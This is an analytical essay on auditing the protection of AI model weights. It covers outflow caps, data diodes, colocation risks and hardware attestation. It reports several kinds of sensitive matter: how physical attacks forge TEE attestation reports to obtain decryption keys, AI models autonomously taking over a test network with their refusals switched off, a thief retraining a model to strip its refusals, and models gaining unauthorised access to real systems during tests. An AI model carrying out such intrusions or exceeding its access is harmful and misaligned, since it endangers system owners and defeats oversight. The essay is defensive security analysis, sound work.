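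How quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on what the thief wants it for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber abilities of leading models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 the open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. On those figures, someone who spends a year stealing a model for its hacking ability would end up with roughly what they could have downloaded for free. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. The loss of value also offers little protection if the thief copies the file in a day, or keeps their access and takes the next model too.

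Scher and Thiergart note that many possible international agreements depend on monitoring every running copy of a model. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitor that data centre closely. A single copy outside would defeat this arrangement for as long as the model remained dangerous, even if it had fallen far behind the leading commercial models.

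A rival may also not need the weights, because it can collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. If rivals can get much of a model's ability this way, even perfect protection of the weights is worth less than its cost suggests. But an imitator, unlike a thief, still needs expertise and has to pay for training. Imitation also complicates the audit, because the attacker uses the service that the site exists to provide, and physical security does not prevent this. The operator should state whether its claim covers only copying or also imitation, because a claim about copying alone is far easier to check.

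### The weights are in several places

Copies of a widely used model exist at the site that trained it, in storage systems that hold its checkpoints, and at sites in several countries that answer customers' requests. Guo and Tomlinson describe storage systems that may share models with outside parties, dedicated machines that move data quickly between internal and external storage, and hardware that several customers use at once. On this shared hardware, one customer may be able to break out of its allotted space and reach adjacent memory.

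Neither of the two known leaks seems to have come from the developer's own data centre. The LLaMA weights leaked after Meta shared them with researchers, and Mistral's leaked after the company shared them with a customer. An auditor could have inspected either company's data centres thoroughly and correctly reported no problems.

If each of ten sites has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of a leak somewhere is

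1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent

so a favourable audit of one site settles only a small part of the question. Chips also face risks outside the building, as the cargo thefts on American roads show. But a chip has a serial number and a chain of receipts, so the operator can usually tell on which stage of the journey it disappeared. A copy of the weights need not show where it came from.

Even within a single building, an AI company may not control who is nearby. In a colocation data centre, several companies rent racks and share the power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) estimates that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of its computing capacity. It warns that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese company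 that is subject to China's intelligence laws.

In a shared data centre, other tenants' staff and the short-term contractors who swap servers during routine maintenance have good reason to be in the building. Shah and Feldman think any of them could plant a surveillance device or replace an ordinary part with an altered one, despite keycards, cameras and access logs. Flaws in shared software and management systems also sometimes let one tenant see into another's equipment. Shah and Feldman consider the risk greater abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for very little vacant space.

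Landlords rarely publicise who their other tenants are, so an auditor should first ask for the tenant list, then find out who carries out repairs and which networks and management systems the tenants share. The abandoned American rule on AI exports would have addressed part of the problem by requiring companies to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman give no example of one tenant stealing another's weights. The largest training sites usually have a single tenant, so shared buildings are probably a bigger concern for sites that run finished models, which still hold complete copies of the weights.

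An operator can make verification much easier by keeping fewer copies of the weights in fewer places. It can also limit its claim to one data hall, as long as nobody takes the result to cover every copy of the model. More sites mostly mean more work, which an auditor with a larger budget can do. Suppliers are a harder problem because each has suppliers of its own, and the auditor has to stop at some point in the chain.

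### Attackers that nobody can imitate

An auditor can't hire a team as capable as RAND's strongest class of attacker, or list everything such attackers would try, because some of their methods are secret.

According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years, and attackers frequently breach high-security government systems. The organisations that run those networks had strong reasons to look for intruders. An auditor who spends a few weeks at a data centre and finds no intruders has therefore learned little about whether state hackers are already inside. IAPS concludes that AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states.

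An operator can avoid this difficulty by claiming to protect against fewer kinds of attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that the AI company Anthropic had in mind for its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections it requires for sufficiently capable models. The list includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states. An auditor could hire people to imitate most of the attackers on the list, though it would be expensive. But a state could still target an operator that hasn't claimed to protect against it, so a foreign intelligence service could obtain the weights even if the audit was correct.

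Governments may also be able to discourage such attacks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders in AI, government and security ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the field's top priority. If deterrence works, it will lower the risk by reducing the number of attempts, but an auditor can't tell from inspecting a building how strongly another government is deterred.

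The same experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. They also rated specifications for top-tier attack exercises as the second most cost-effective project on their list. The field still has to develop both, so an auditor has no agreed method for testing whether a site could withstand an attack by a state. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and attack exercises to AI companies. The paper discloses this, and RAND's independent reviewers checked the recommendations with the conflict in mind.

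### Settings that change after the audit

An administrator can give someone permission to read the weights in a few seconds and withdraw it just as quickly, whereas moving a fence takes days and anyone can see that it has moved. If an important setting is wrong for three days in a year, an auditor who visits on one randomly chosen day has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, although three days may be plenty of time to copy the weights. Guo and Tomlinson's criticism of audits that rely on snapshots therefore applies especially to weights.

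This is probably the weakest of the five premises, because software is also much easier to check than a fence. A program can compare who has access against the approved list every minute and send the result to the auditor. Nobody can test every door that often, and physical controls can fail unnoticed too, as the cameras at Y-12 did. In addition, some of the strongest protections for weights are hardware devices that do one fixed job and that an auditor can seal.

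The remaining difficulty is trust, because the people who can change a setting may also be able to change the program that reports it. An operator can divide those powers between different staff. It can also give the auditor sole control of the reporting program, but many companies would be reluctant to let an outsider run software next to their most valuable files.

### The same attacker against chips and weights

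People usually have burglars in mind when they call chip security easy to verify, but spies when they call weight security hard to verify. Comparing the two against the same attacker would show how much of the difference comes from the chips and weights themselves.

One hypothetical attacker is a criminal gang from RAND's third class, with whatever skills the job requires, including burglary. Another is a leading state from the fifth class, acting against a site in another country whose owner and guards want to stop it.

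| Attacker | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Testers can imitate the raid. The next count shows any loss, which is limited to what fits in a few vehicles. | Testers can imitate most of the attack. No later count shows a loss, and one success yields the whole model. |
| Leading state | Testers can't imitate the attack. The next count still shows any loss, and a large theft is still slow and heavy. | Testers can't imitate the attack. No later count shows a loss, and one success yields the whole model. |

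Auditing chip security against the gang is manageable. Testers can measure the sensors, time the guards and stage a mock raid, and if their estimate is too optimistic, the stock records will show it. For weights, each realistic imitation of the gang's attack costs up to $1 million. Twenty would cost up to $20 million, which is a lot for an audit but well below what some developers spend on training a model. But to meet the 5 per cent standard in the table above, the auditor would need to see 1,169 of these attacks fail, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. Checking the protection of weights is therefore considerably harder, even against ordinary criminals, because a single successful attack is enough to compromise them.

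A state that wanted the chips could bribe the guards, forge delivery papers and disable the alarms, and no auditor could guarantee that it wouldn't get a few servers out. But a random check of the declared chips would be just as likely to reveal a large theft by a state as one by a gang. The inspector doesn't need to know how good the state's spies are, as long as the test can tell a working chip from a dummy. In practice, a state that wants chips would probably buy them through front companies instead of burgling a data centre.

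When the state wants the weights, the audit is especially difficult because the auditor can neither imitate the attack nor detect a theft afterwards by counting what remains. An inspector who doesn't know the attacker's strength can still check whether chips are missing, but has no such check for weights and must rely on the defences having worked the first time.

The size of the contrast also depends on the claim being verified. The claim that no leading state could steal even one server from a building is about as hard to verify as the same claim about weights, so most of the contrast disappears when both claims are about preventing any theft. Operators and auditors don't ask for that assurance about servers because losing one hardly matters. When the claims are about how much has been lost, the contrast remains whoever the attacker is. Scher and Thiergart's comparison therefore rests mainly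 on the nature of the two assets. Assuming a stronger attacker makes the gap much wider, because an auditor of weights can then no longer rely on attack exercises.

### How AI is changing the attacker

In 2024, RAND described its attacker classes by their people, time and money, because a difficult hacking operation then needed many skilled people. The need for skilled people is now falling. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

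The network, called Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a way in for the models to find in its earlier test networks, but not in this one. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the design had gone through a security review. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

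| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts the 95 per cent lower bound on its chance of success on this network at 78 per cent. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, though without any passwords.

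The effect of other conditions is harder to judge. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than the test required.

RAND gave its weakest class of attacker, a lone amateur, a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost of $168. This doesn't mean that an amateur can now steal from an AI data centre, because the $168 covers only the use of the model, and few people can get a version without safeguards. Taking over a network is also only one stage of stealing weights. The models didn't have to get a terabyte of data past anyone who was looking for it, and no AI model can yet bribe a technician as a patient intelligence officer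 would.

Tests on real products suggest a more limited advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol find previously unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. The most skilled hacking by a leading state may therefore still need people, at least as of GPT-6 Astra.

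Attacks outside the laboratory have been less sophisticated still. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC, as summarised in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, partly with the help of open models. A data centre with basic controls in place should be able to withstand such attacks.

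That could change when gangs get models as capable as the Astra pair. For now, OpenAI's safeguards make this harder. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tries to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. With an open model, no company controls what users do. GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, so if open models still trailed by 6 to 10 months, one of similar ability would be freely available between March and July 2027. AISI's caution about recent advances applies to this projection too. A thief who stole the Astra weights would not have to wait for an open model, and could retrain Astra to remove its refusals.

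An audit can therefore go out of date even if nothing at the site changes. A gang of ten with a million dollars is more dangerous in December 2026 than when RAND described it, and an operator that could hold it off in 2024 may no longer be able to. In its response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC describes the progress of leading models as changing the risks for every organisation. An operator should date its claim and state which AI models it assumes the attacker can use.

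Auditors can use the same tools. At $168 a run, 1,169 attacks on a copy of the operator's network would cost about $200,000, compared with up to $1.2 billion for human teams imitating the gang. The auditor would need a version of the model with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI offers to approved security users. Repeated attacks by one model are not independent, and none would test the guards or the technicians, so a long series of failures would be weaker evidence of security than it might seem. A success would be much easier to interpret, because the auditor would have found a way into the network for a few hundred dollars.

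## Limiting how fast data can leave

An outflow limit protects model weights without requiring an inspector to know how skilled a thief might be. The operator keeps the weights in a closed zone and caps the amount of data that can leave it each second. Even a thief who has taken over every computer inside then needs days or months to send a copy out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that AI models produce, notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre in total, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

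RAND included a hardware cap on how fast data can leave among its SL4 measures in 2024. Scher and Thiergart credit the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. His idea relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers, so a connection can be fast enough for the site's users but far too slow for a thief to copy the weights.

### How slow the connection must be

The basic calculation is a single division:

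time to copy the weights = file size in bits ÷ cap in bits per second

A one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits. The table shows how long the file would take to leave at different connection speeds, and how many tokens of ordinary output the same connection could carry at two bytes per token.

| Cap | Time to copy one terabyte | Output the cap allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 6.25 billion tokens a second |
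| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 62.5 million tokens a second |
| 16 megabits a second | 5.8 days | 1 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 62,500 tokens a second |
| 0.25 megabits a second | about a year | about 16,000 tokens a second |

A site that produces a million tokens a second therefore needs a cap of at least 16 megabits a second. At that rate, copying out the weights file would take about six days. An auditor should assume that a thief can use the whole cap. Doing so at busy times would crowd out customers' answers and lead to complaints, but traffic falls at night.

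Six days is long enough if the operator's staff would notice the transfer within a day and cut the connection. If they might never notice, copying the weights should take about a year, by which time open models may have caught up. A limit that strict would allow 16,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. This might suit a research team or a government department, but not a popular public service.

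Storing a model at lower precision also shrinks the file. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter may be enough for a thief who can retrain the model afterwards. For a model that normally uses one byte per parameter, all the times in the table would then shrink by a factor of eight. The 93 days would become 12, and the six days would become 17 hours. Operators should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief.

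Text also suits a low cap unusually well because it takes up little data. A one-megabyte image uses as much of the cap as 500,000 tokens, so a site that generates images or video needs a much faster connection.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a way to tighten the cap for the most capable models. A weaker "gateway" model writes the text that the customer sees, and sends questions to the stronger model whose answers take up only a few bits. At ten bits per request, the figure in the paper's title, a thousand requests a second would need only 10 kilobits a second. A terabyte would take 25 years to leave at that speed. The drawback is that customers would read the weaker model's work, improved by hints from the stronger one.

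### Isolated zones for weights

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system that needs direct access to the weights, for training or for running a model, into isolated zones called Weight Enclaves. The enclaves sit inside a larger network that also has no outside connection. Data that gets through the rate cap would still have to escape from this larger network.

Hardware enforces the cap on how fast data can leave, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a speed. Each operator chooses one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so an auditor has to check the operator's calculation as well as its equipment.

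Researchers and AI agents outside the zone can send it requests and approved code, but nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. To save bandwidth, the operator can remove a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or combine many results into one. A highly capable model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, for weaker models to carry out.

The design is mainly for companies close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect these companies' best models to be worth more for internal work than for serving customers. The design depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the zone. Where they are not, the draft calls for other controls.

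Each zone must fit within one facility, and no network connection may join two zones directly. Transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted physical media. An operator that sends out one one-terabyte drive a day moves an average of 93 megabits a second, 93 times what a cap of one megabit a second allows. At such a site, the auditor should check the record of drives at least as carefully as the cap.

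### One-way links and RAND's inference sites

A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending a signal back. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it usually adds extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

RAND's design for secure inference data centres, published in August 2026, relies on data diodes. The sites would only run finished models, which makes these one-way links much more practical. New weights can come in through an inward diode, and because nothing can leave that way, an auditor can omit the link when calculating how fast data can get out.

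The site still has to send out the model's answers. A diode on the outgoing link would stop an attacker from sending commands back through it but wouldn't limit how much data leaves, so the site would need a cap there as well. RAND also wants formal proofs for the protocols that the separate parts of the site use to exchange data. The design includes only the features the site needs, down to the circuits, which leaves less to prove or inspect.

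RAND intends the design to protect algorithms and the data users send, as well as the weights. It recommends that interested organisations start on detailed designs and prototypes now, so an auditor can't yet examine a finished example.

### Anthropic's outflow controls

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company that limits outflow to protect its own weights. It announced "preliminary" controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new measures, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on the release, describes them as more experimental than the others.

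The controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer if traffic is unusual. Anthropic found that introducing the controls forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected to eventually set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as an example of a company using outflow limits for strong guarantees, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

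Anthropic still listed outflow limits among its ten protections for model weights in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six, so the public can't tell whether the outflow limits have a known weakness. The company also doesn't appear to have published the maximum transfer rate. It has good reason to keep such details from attackers, but outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take without knowing that rate.

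Anthropic has also been exploring fully isolated networks. According to *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of earlier plans, it wanted to simulate them on a very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections and physical security to match. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase until September and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

By 19 October the company was more optimistic. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity. It had started adding the necessary controls to its working systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not focused on corresponding physical security. Such isolation protects weights much better against a remote hacker than against someone who can walk in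 with a drive.

### Checking that the cap works

An auditor can test a cap by sending a large file of random data out of the zone and timing it. Under a cap of one megabit a second, a one-gigabyte file takes at least 2.2 hours, so if it arrives in ten minutes, the cap isn't working. This test is much more informative than a single failed attack, because the result doesn't depend on the sender's skill. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues use for their cap also requires testing whether data can escape, but lets the operator decide how often to do so.

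The auditor also has to find out what enforces the limit. If it is a setting on a network switch, anyone with an administrator's password may be able to raise the limit after the auditor leaves. A device that physically cannot send data faster is more reliable. The auditor can examine it, seal it, and repeat the timing test on later visits in case someone has defeated the seal.

Finding every outgoing connection is harder than testing one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that a rate limit is effective only if it covers all output connections at every location that stores the weights. Suppose a zone has a one-megabit connection for its users and a forgotten one-gigabit connection for maintenance. Copying the weights would then take 2.2 hours instead of 93 days. The relevant figure is the combined speed of all outgoing connections, including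 those at other sites that hold the same model.

The zones that Guo and Tomlinson identify in a data centre are a good starting point for listing its external links. The access zone handles logins, web portals and data transfers. The management zone runs the software that schedules jobs, configures the network and monitors the equipment. The storage systems may exchange data with storage systems elsewhere. Each of these can have its own route out of the building.

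The operator's network diagram may omit some routes out, so the auditor should also follow the cables. This is manageable in the enclosures the SL5 draft requires, because the walls are continuous, wireless devices are forbidden, and every cable must pass through a known opening. It is harder in an ordinary data hall, which may have hundreds of cables running into rooms shared with other tenants.

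People who work on AI security can be wrong about whether a system is connected to the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a later statement by the company, attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. The incidents didn't involve the theft of weights, but a similar mistake at a weight store would make its cap on outgoing data useless.

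A technician's laptop creates another route out while it is plugged in for maintenance, so the auditor should check who may connect one and whether unused sockets are disabled. Replaced parts can also carry data out. A storage drive keeps its contents when the power goes off, unlike an AI chip's main memory, so a drive returned under warranty could contain the weights.

The safest rule is that no drive leaves the zone intact, except for approved transfers of encrypted data. The auditor can then check that every delivered drive's serial number matches a drive still on site, a destruction record or an approved transfer. The same kind of stock count works for chips. The count can't show whether somebody has copied a drive's contents onto an undeclared device, so the site still needs searches at the door.

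If the operator relies on its staff to notice a theft, the auditor should test that as well. With permission from senior managers, a tester could start an unexplained transfer of harmless data and see how long staff take to stop it. If they take eight days, a cap that delays a thief by only six will not prevent the theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends requiring every message that leaves the server to correspond to an incoming request, which would make suspicious traffic easier to spot.

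### The cost to training across several sites

A cap around a single site doesn't slow the exchange of data between its chips, because that traffic stays inside the site. But a cap can slow training when a company spreads one run over several sites, perhaps because no single site has enough electricity. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and an update can contain a number for every parameter, so it can be about as large as the weights file. At one megabit a second, sending a single one-terabyte update would take 93 days.

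Scher and Thiergart compare outflow limits with a separate proposal to stop groups of chips from training a model together by restricting the connections between them. They suggest that making each exchange take ten hours might be enough to discourage such training. But a cap that let a thief copy the weights in ten hours, which for a terabyte means 222 megabits a second, would clearly be inadequate. A cap strict enough to protect the weights will therefore usually be far too strict to allow training over the network.

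Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make training across distant sites infeasible. They mention, as a speculative option, exchanging updates once a day on physical media during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made secure enough against attacks by states.

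Backups have the same problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests setting the limit so that the weights can still be copied in principle, for example for regular backups. But with a cap of one megabit per second, a backup would take about three months. Operators with strict caps will have to keep their backups inside the zone or move them on encrypted drives.

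An operator that trains at several sites will be under constant pressure to make exceptions to the cap on outgoing data. Auditors should ask for a list of every time someone raised or bypassed the cap, with the reason, the amount of data and the names of those who approved it.

### What the cap doesn't protect

A network cap does not stop an insider who carries the weights out on a drive. The operator has to rely on measures such as searches, a ban on personal devices and the rule that nobody works in the zone alone.

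A cap also doesn't protect copies held outside the data centre. These include any weights still on researchers' laptops and other outside hardware, though in 2025 Thiergart expected companies to gradually stop keeping them there. They also include copies that a developer shares with researchers or customers, which seem to have been the source of both known leaks.

Many valuable secrets are much smaller than the weights. At one megabit a second, 100 megabytes of source code could leave in about 13 minutes, and an encryption key in less than a thousandth of a second. RAND's separate security levels for research ideas are more relevant to these secrets. Keys need particular care if the operator sends weights out on encrypted drives, because anyone with both a drive and its key has the model. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations involving such keys.

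A cap also does little to stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers, since it has to let those answers out. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company's definition of a successful imitation attack requires about 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement in the imitator's abilities. At 2,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts come to only 40 megabytes, which would pass through a cap of one megabit per second in just over five minutes.

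## Proving security through the hardware itself

An outflow limit slows a thief who is copying the weights, and encryption makes the copy useless without the key. The operator has to decide which machines may receive the key, and an auditor has to find out whether that decision is sound. Attestation helps with both by having each chip send a signed report of its identity and the software it is running before it receives the key. The auditor can check the same report without entering the building.

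The decrypted weights then stay inside a trusted execution environment, hidden from the machine's administrators. The industry calls this combination confidential computing. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked adopting it for weights and other key parts of AI systems as the field's fourth most important priority.

### From the factory to the decryption key

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes how attestation works on server processors. With the release of the key added, the procedure has five steps:

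1. The maker builds a secret into the chip and issues a certificate for a signing key that comes from this secret.
2. When the protected software starts, the chip measures it by computing its hash, or fingerprint.
3. An outsider sends a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement.
4. The outsider uses the maker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the measurement with the one for the approved software.
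5. If everything matches, a server called a key broker encrypts the weights' key so that only the software the chip has just measured can open it. Otherwise the broker sends nothing.

Several programs usually start one after another, so many designs combine them into a single number:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next program)

The machine does this calculation before it starts each program. If an intruder changes one character in the second program, the final number is completely different. A malicious program can't erase its own trace, because its hash is already in the number before it runs.

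A recent example of the fifth step is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. It is meant for developers who have to run their models on a customer's servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE has tried the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. However, the 91 checks in the public test suite use made-up evidence and skip the verification of the AI chip. Passing them shows an auditor that the code's logic works, but gives no evidence about the chips at the site.

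The necessary hardware is already common. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 and H200 and the later Blackwell generation among the AI chips with trusted execution environments. Each chip's environment works with a similar one in the server's CPU, and the two encrypt the data passing between them. Official guidance is less advanced. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft report on confidential computing in the cloud, opened for comment on 29 May.

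Attestation is a good way to detect changes to software and settings after an audit. An auditor could request a new report from every server each hour, and an unapproved change to the measured software would appear in the next one.

### What a correct report leaves open

A correct report establishes that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. If that software has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it while the report remains correct. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that a trusted execution environment can't protect its data from vulnerable code running inside it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, likewise leaves the adopter to deal with flaws in the protected program, its operating system and the firmware. If the approved program for answering customers had a bug that made it return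 parts of its memory in response to a badly formed request, every report would still be correct while the weights leaked out.

Mathematical proof can rule out some such flaws. In the talk *flexHEG*, the researcher David Dalrymple credits a project by the American defence research agency DARPA between 2013 and 2017 with showing that software can be entirely free of exploitable bugs. This is harder to prove for the software that runs a large AI model, because it is big and developers change it constantly.

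Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine approved, individually harmless operations to copy data out, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop this. They mention two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that attests to the order of a chip's tasks as well as their content. The other is for the operator to allow only a few large, fixed programs that somebody has verified both separately and together. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would make the operator's software harder to build.

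An auditor also has to ask who controls the keys. According to Sakurai, the maker knows either the chip's signing key or the secret behind it, so anyone who obtained the maker's records could forge reports. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says a government could force a maker to disclose such keys, but calls this speculative. A more ordinary risk is that an administrator who can edit the broker's list of approved software could add a program that copies the weights to a disk. The chip would then correctly report that it was running an approved program. The operator should require at least two people to approve changes to the list, and the auditor could be one of them.

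Finally, the report contains nothing about the building the machine is in. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that the makers assume nobody is tampering with the machine, but the report gives no evidence that the machine is somewhere tampering would be difficult. The essay uses Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected machines, so anyone with a suitable Intel server can run it in a basement and produce a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

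### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that made the missing evidence about the building a much more serious problem. All three require physical access to a server. They defeat the trusted execution environments in Intel's processors (SGX and TDX) and AMD's (SEV-SNP).

| Attack | Protection defeated | Cost of equipment | Result |
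|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with an older type of memory | About $1,000 | A signing key for forging reports, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to data in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with current memory | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, including signing keys for reports, in about 15 minutes |

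The prices of the first two come from The Hacker News (2025), and the times come from the essay. Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers behind Battering RAM, said in a statement from his university, KU Leuven, that an attacker needs only limited physical access to a server's motherboard. The equipment for any of the three costs less than half a per cent of the price of an eight-chip AI server.

The researchers used a key obtained through TEE.fail to forge a report full of meaningless measurements, and it still passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust. The attack also affects AI chips, although it targets the processor next to them. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protections and run AI workloads without any trusted execution environment. The chips' dependence on the processor is partly built in, since Thiergart and colleagues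 note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's processor to isolate their memory and verify their code.

Forged reports are the main danger to model weights. A thief who has one server's signing key can write a report claiming that the server is running approved software and send it to the key broker. The broker accepts the valid signature and releases the key that decrypts the weights. Pogorelec makes the same point about OPAQUE's standard, where a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief produced it. The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted file and a connection to the broker, so keeping the broker on an isolated network helps. But in a site with 100,000 chips, the thief needs the signing key from only one of roughly 12,500 servers.

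Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks were outside the protection it had promised, citing a paper it had published in 2021. It also said it would not list them in the public register of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same view, and AMD planned no fix.

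This is a reasonable position for a company that sells processors, because it can't guard its customers' buildings. But it weakens the case of an operator that cites those processors as evidence of security against spies. The SL5 draft requires AI chips that can protect a model even during a physical attack on the hardware. The makers of the processors that current AI chips rely on say their products don't offer this protection.

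Confidential computing is still useful despite these attacks. The researchers carried them out on their own machines in their own laboratories. The essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker there would have to get equipment past these controls, fit it to a live system and retrieve the data. Without confidential computing, any administrator with enough remote access might be able to read the weights. Using it lets an auditor concentrate on the much smaller group of people who can touch the servers, write the approved code or control the keys, most of whom have to pass through physical access checks.

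### Fixes since the attacks

SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update can fix the flaw behind Battering RAM. Intel says a feature of its newer server processors gives some additional protection against that attack. Sakurai traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt their memory, which makers can change only by redesigning the hardware. An earlier version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. In September 2026, Sakurai still thought it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

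Some physical attacks are easier to fix. AMD also considered the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* out of scope, but in December 2025 it released firmware updates against it for several generations of its server processors. An auditor should therefore ask for a site's firmware versions as well as its processor model numbers.

Most of the recent work is meant to show that a trusted party holds a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, the owner of a group of servers signs a certificate for each processor's unique number. An outsider who receives an attestation report checks that the owner has signed a certificate for the processor number in the report. Each check takes about 5 milliseconds, so checking 12,500 servers one after another would add about a minute. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors.

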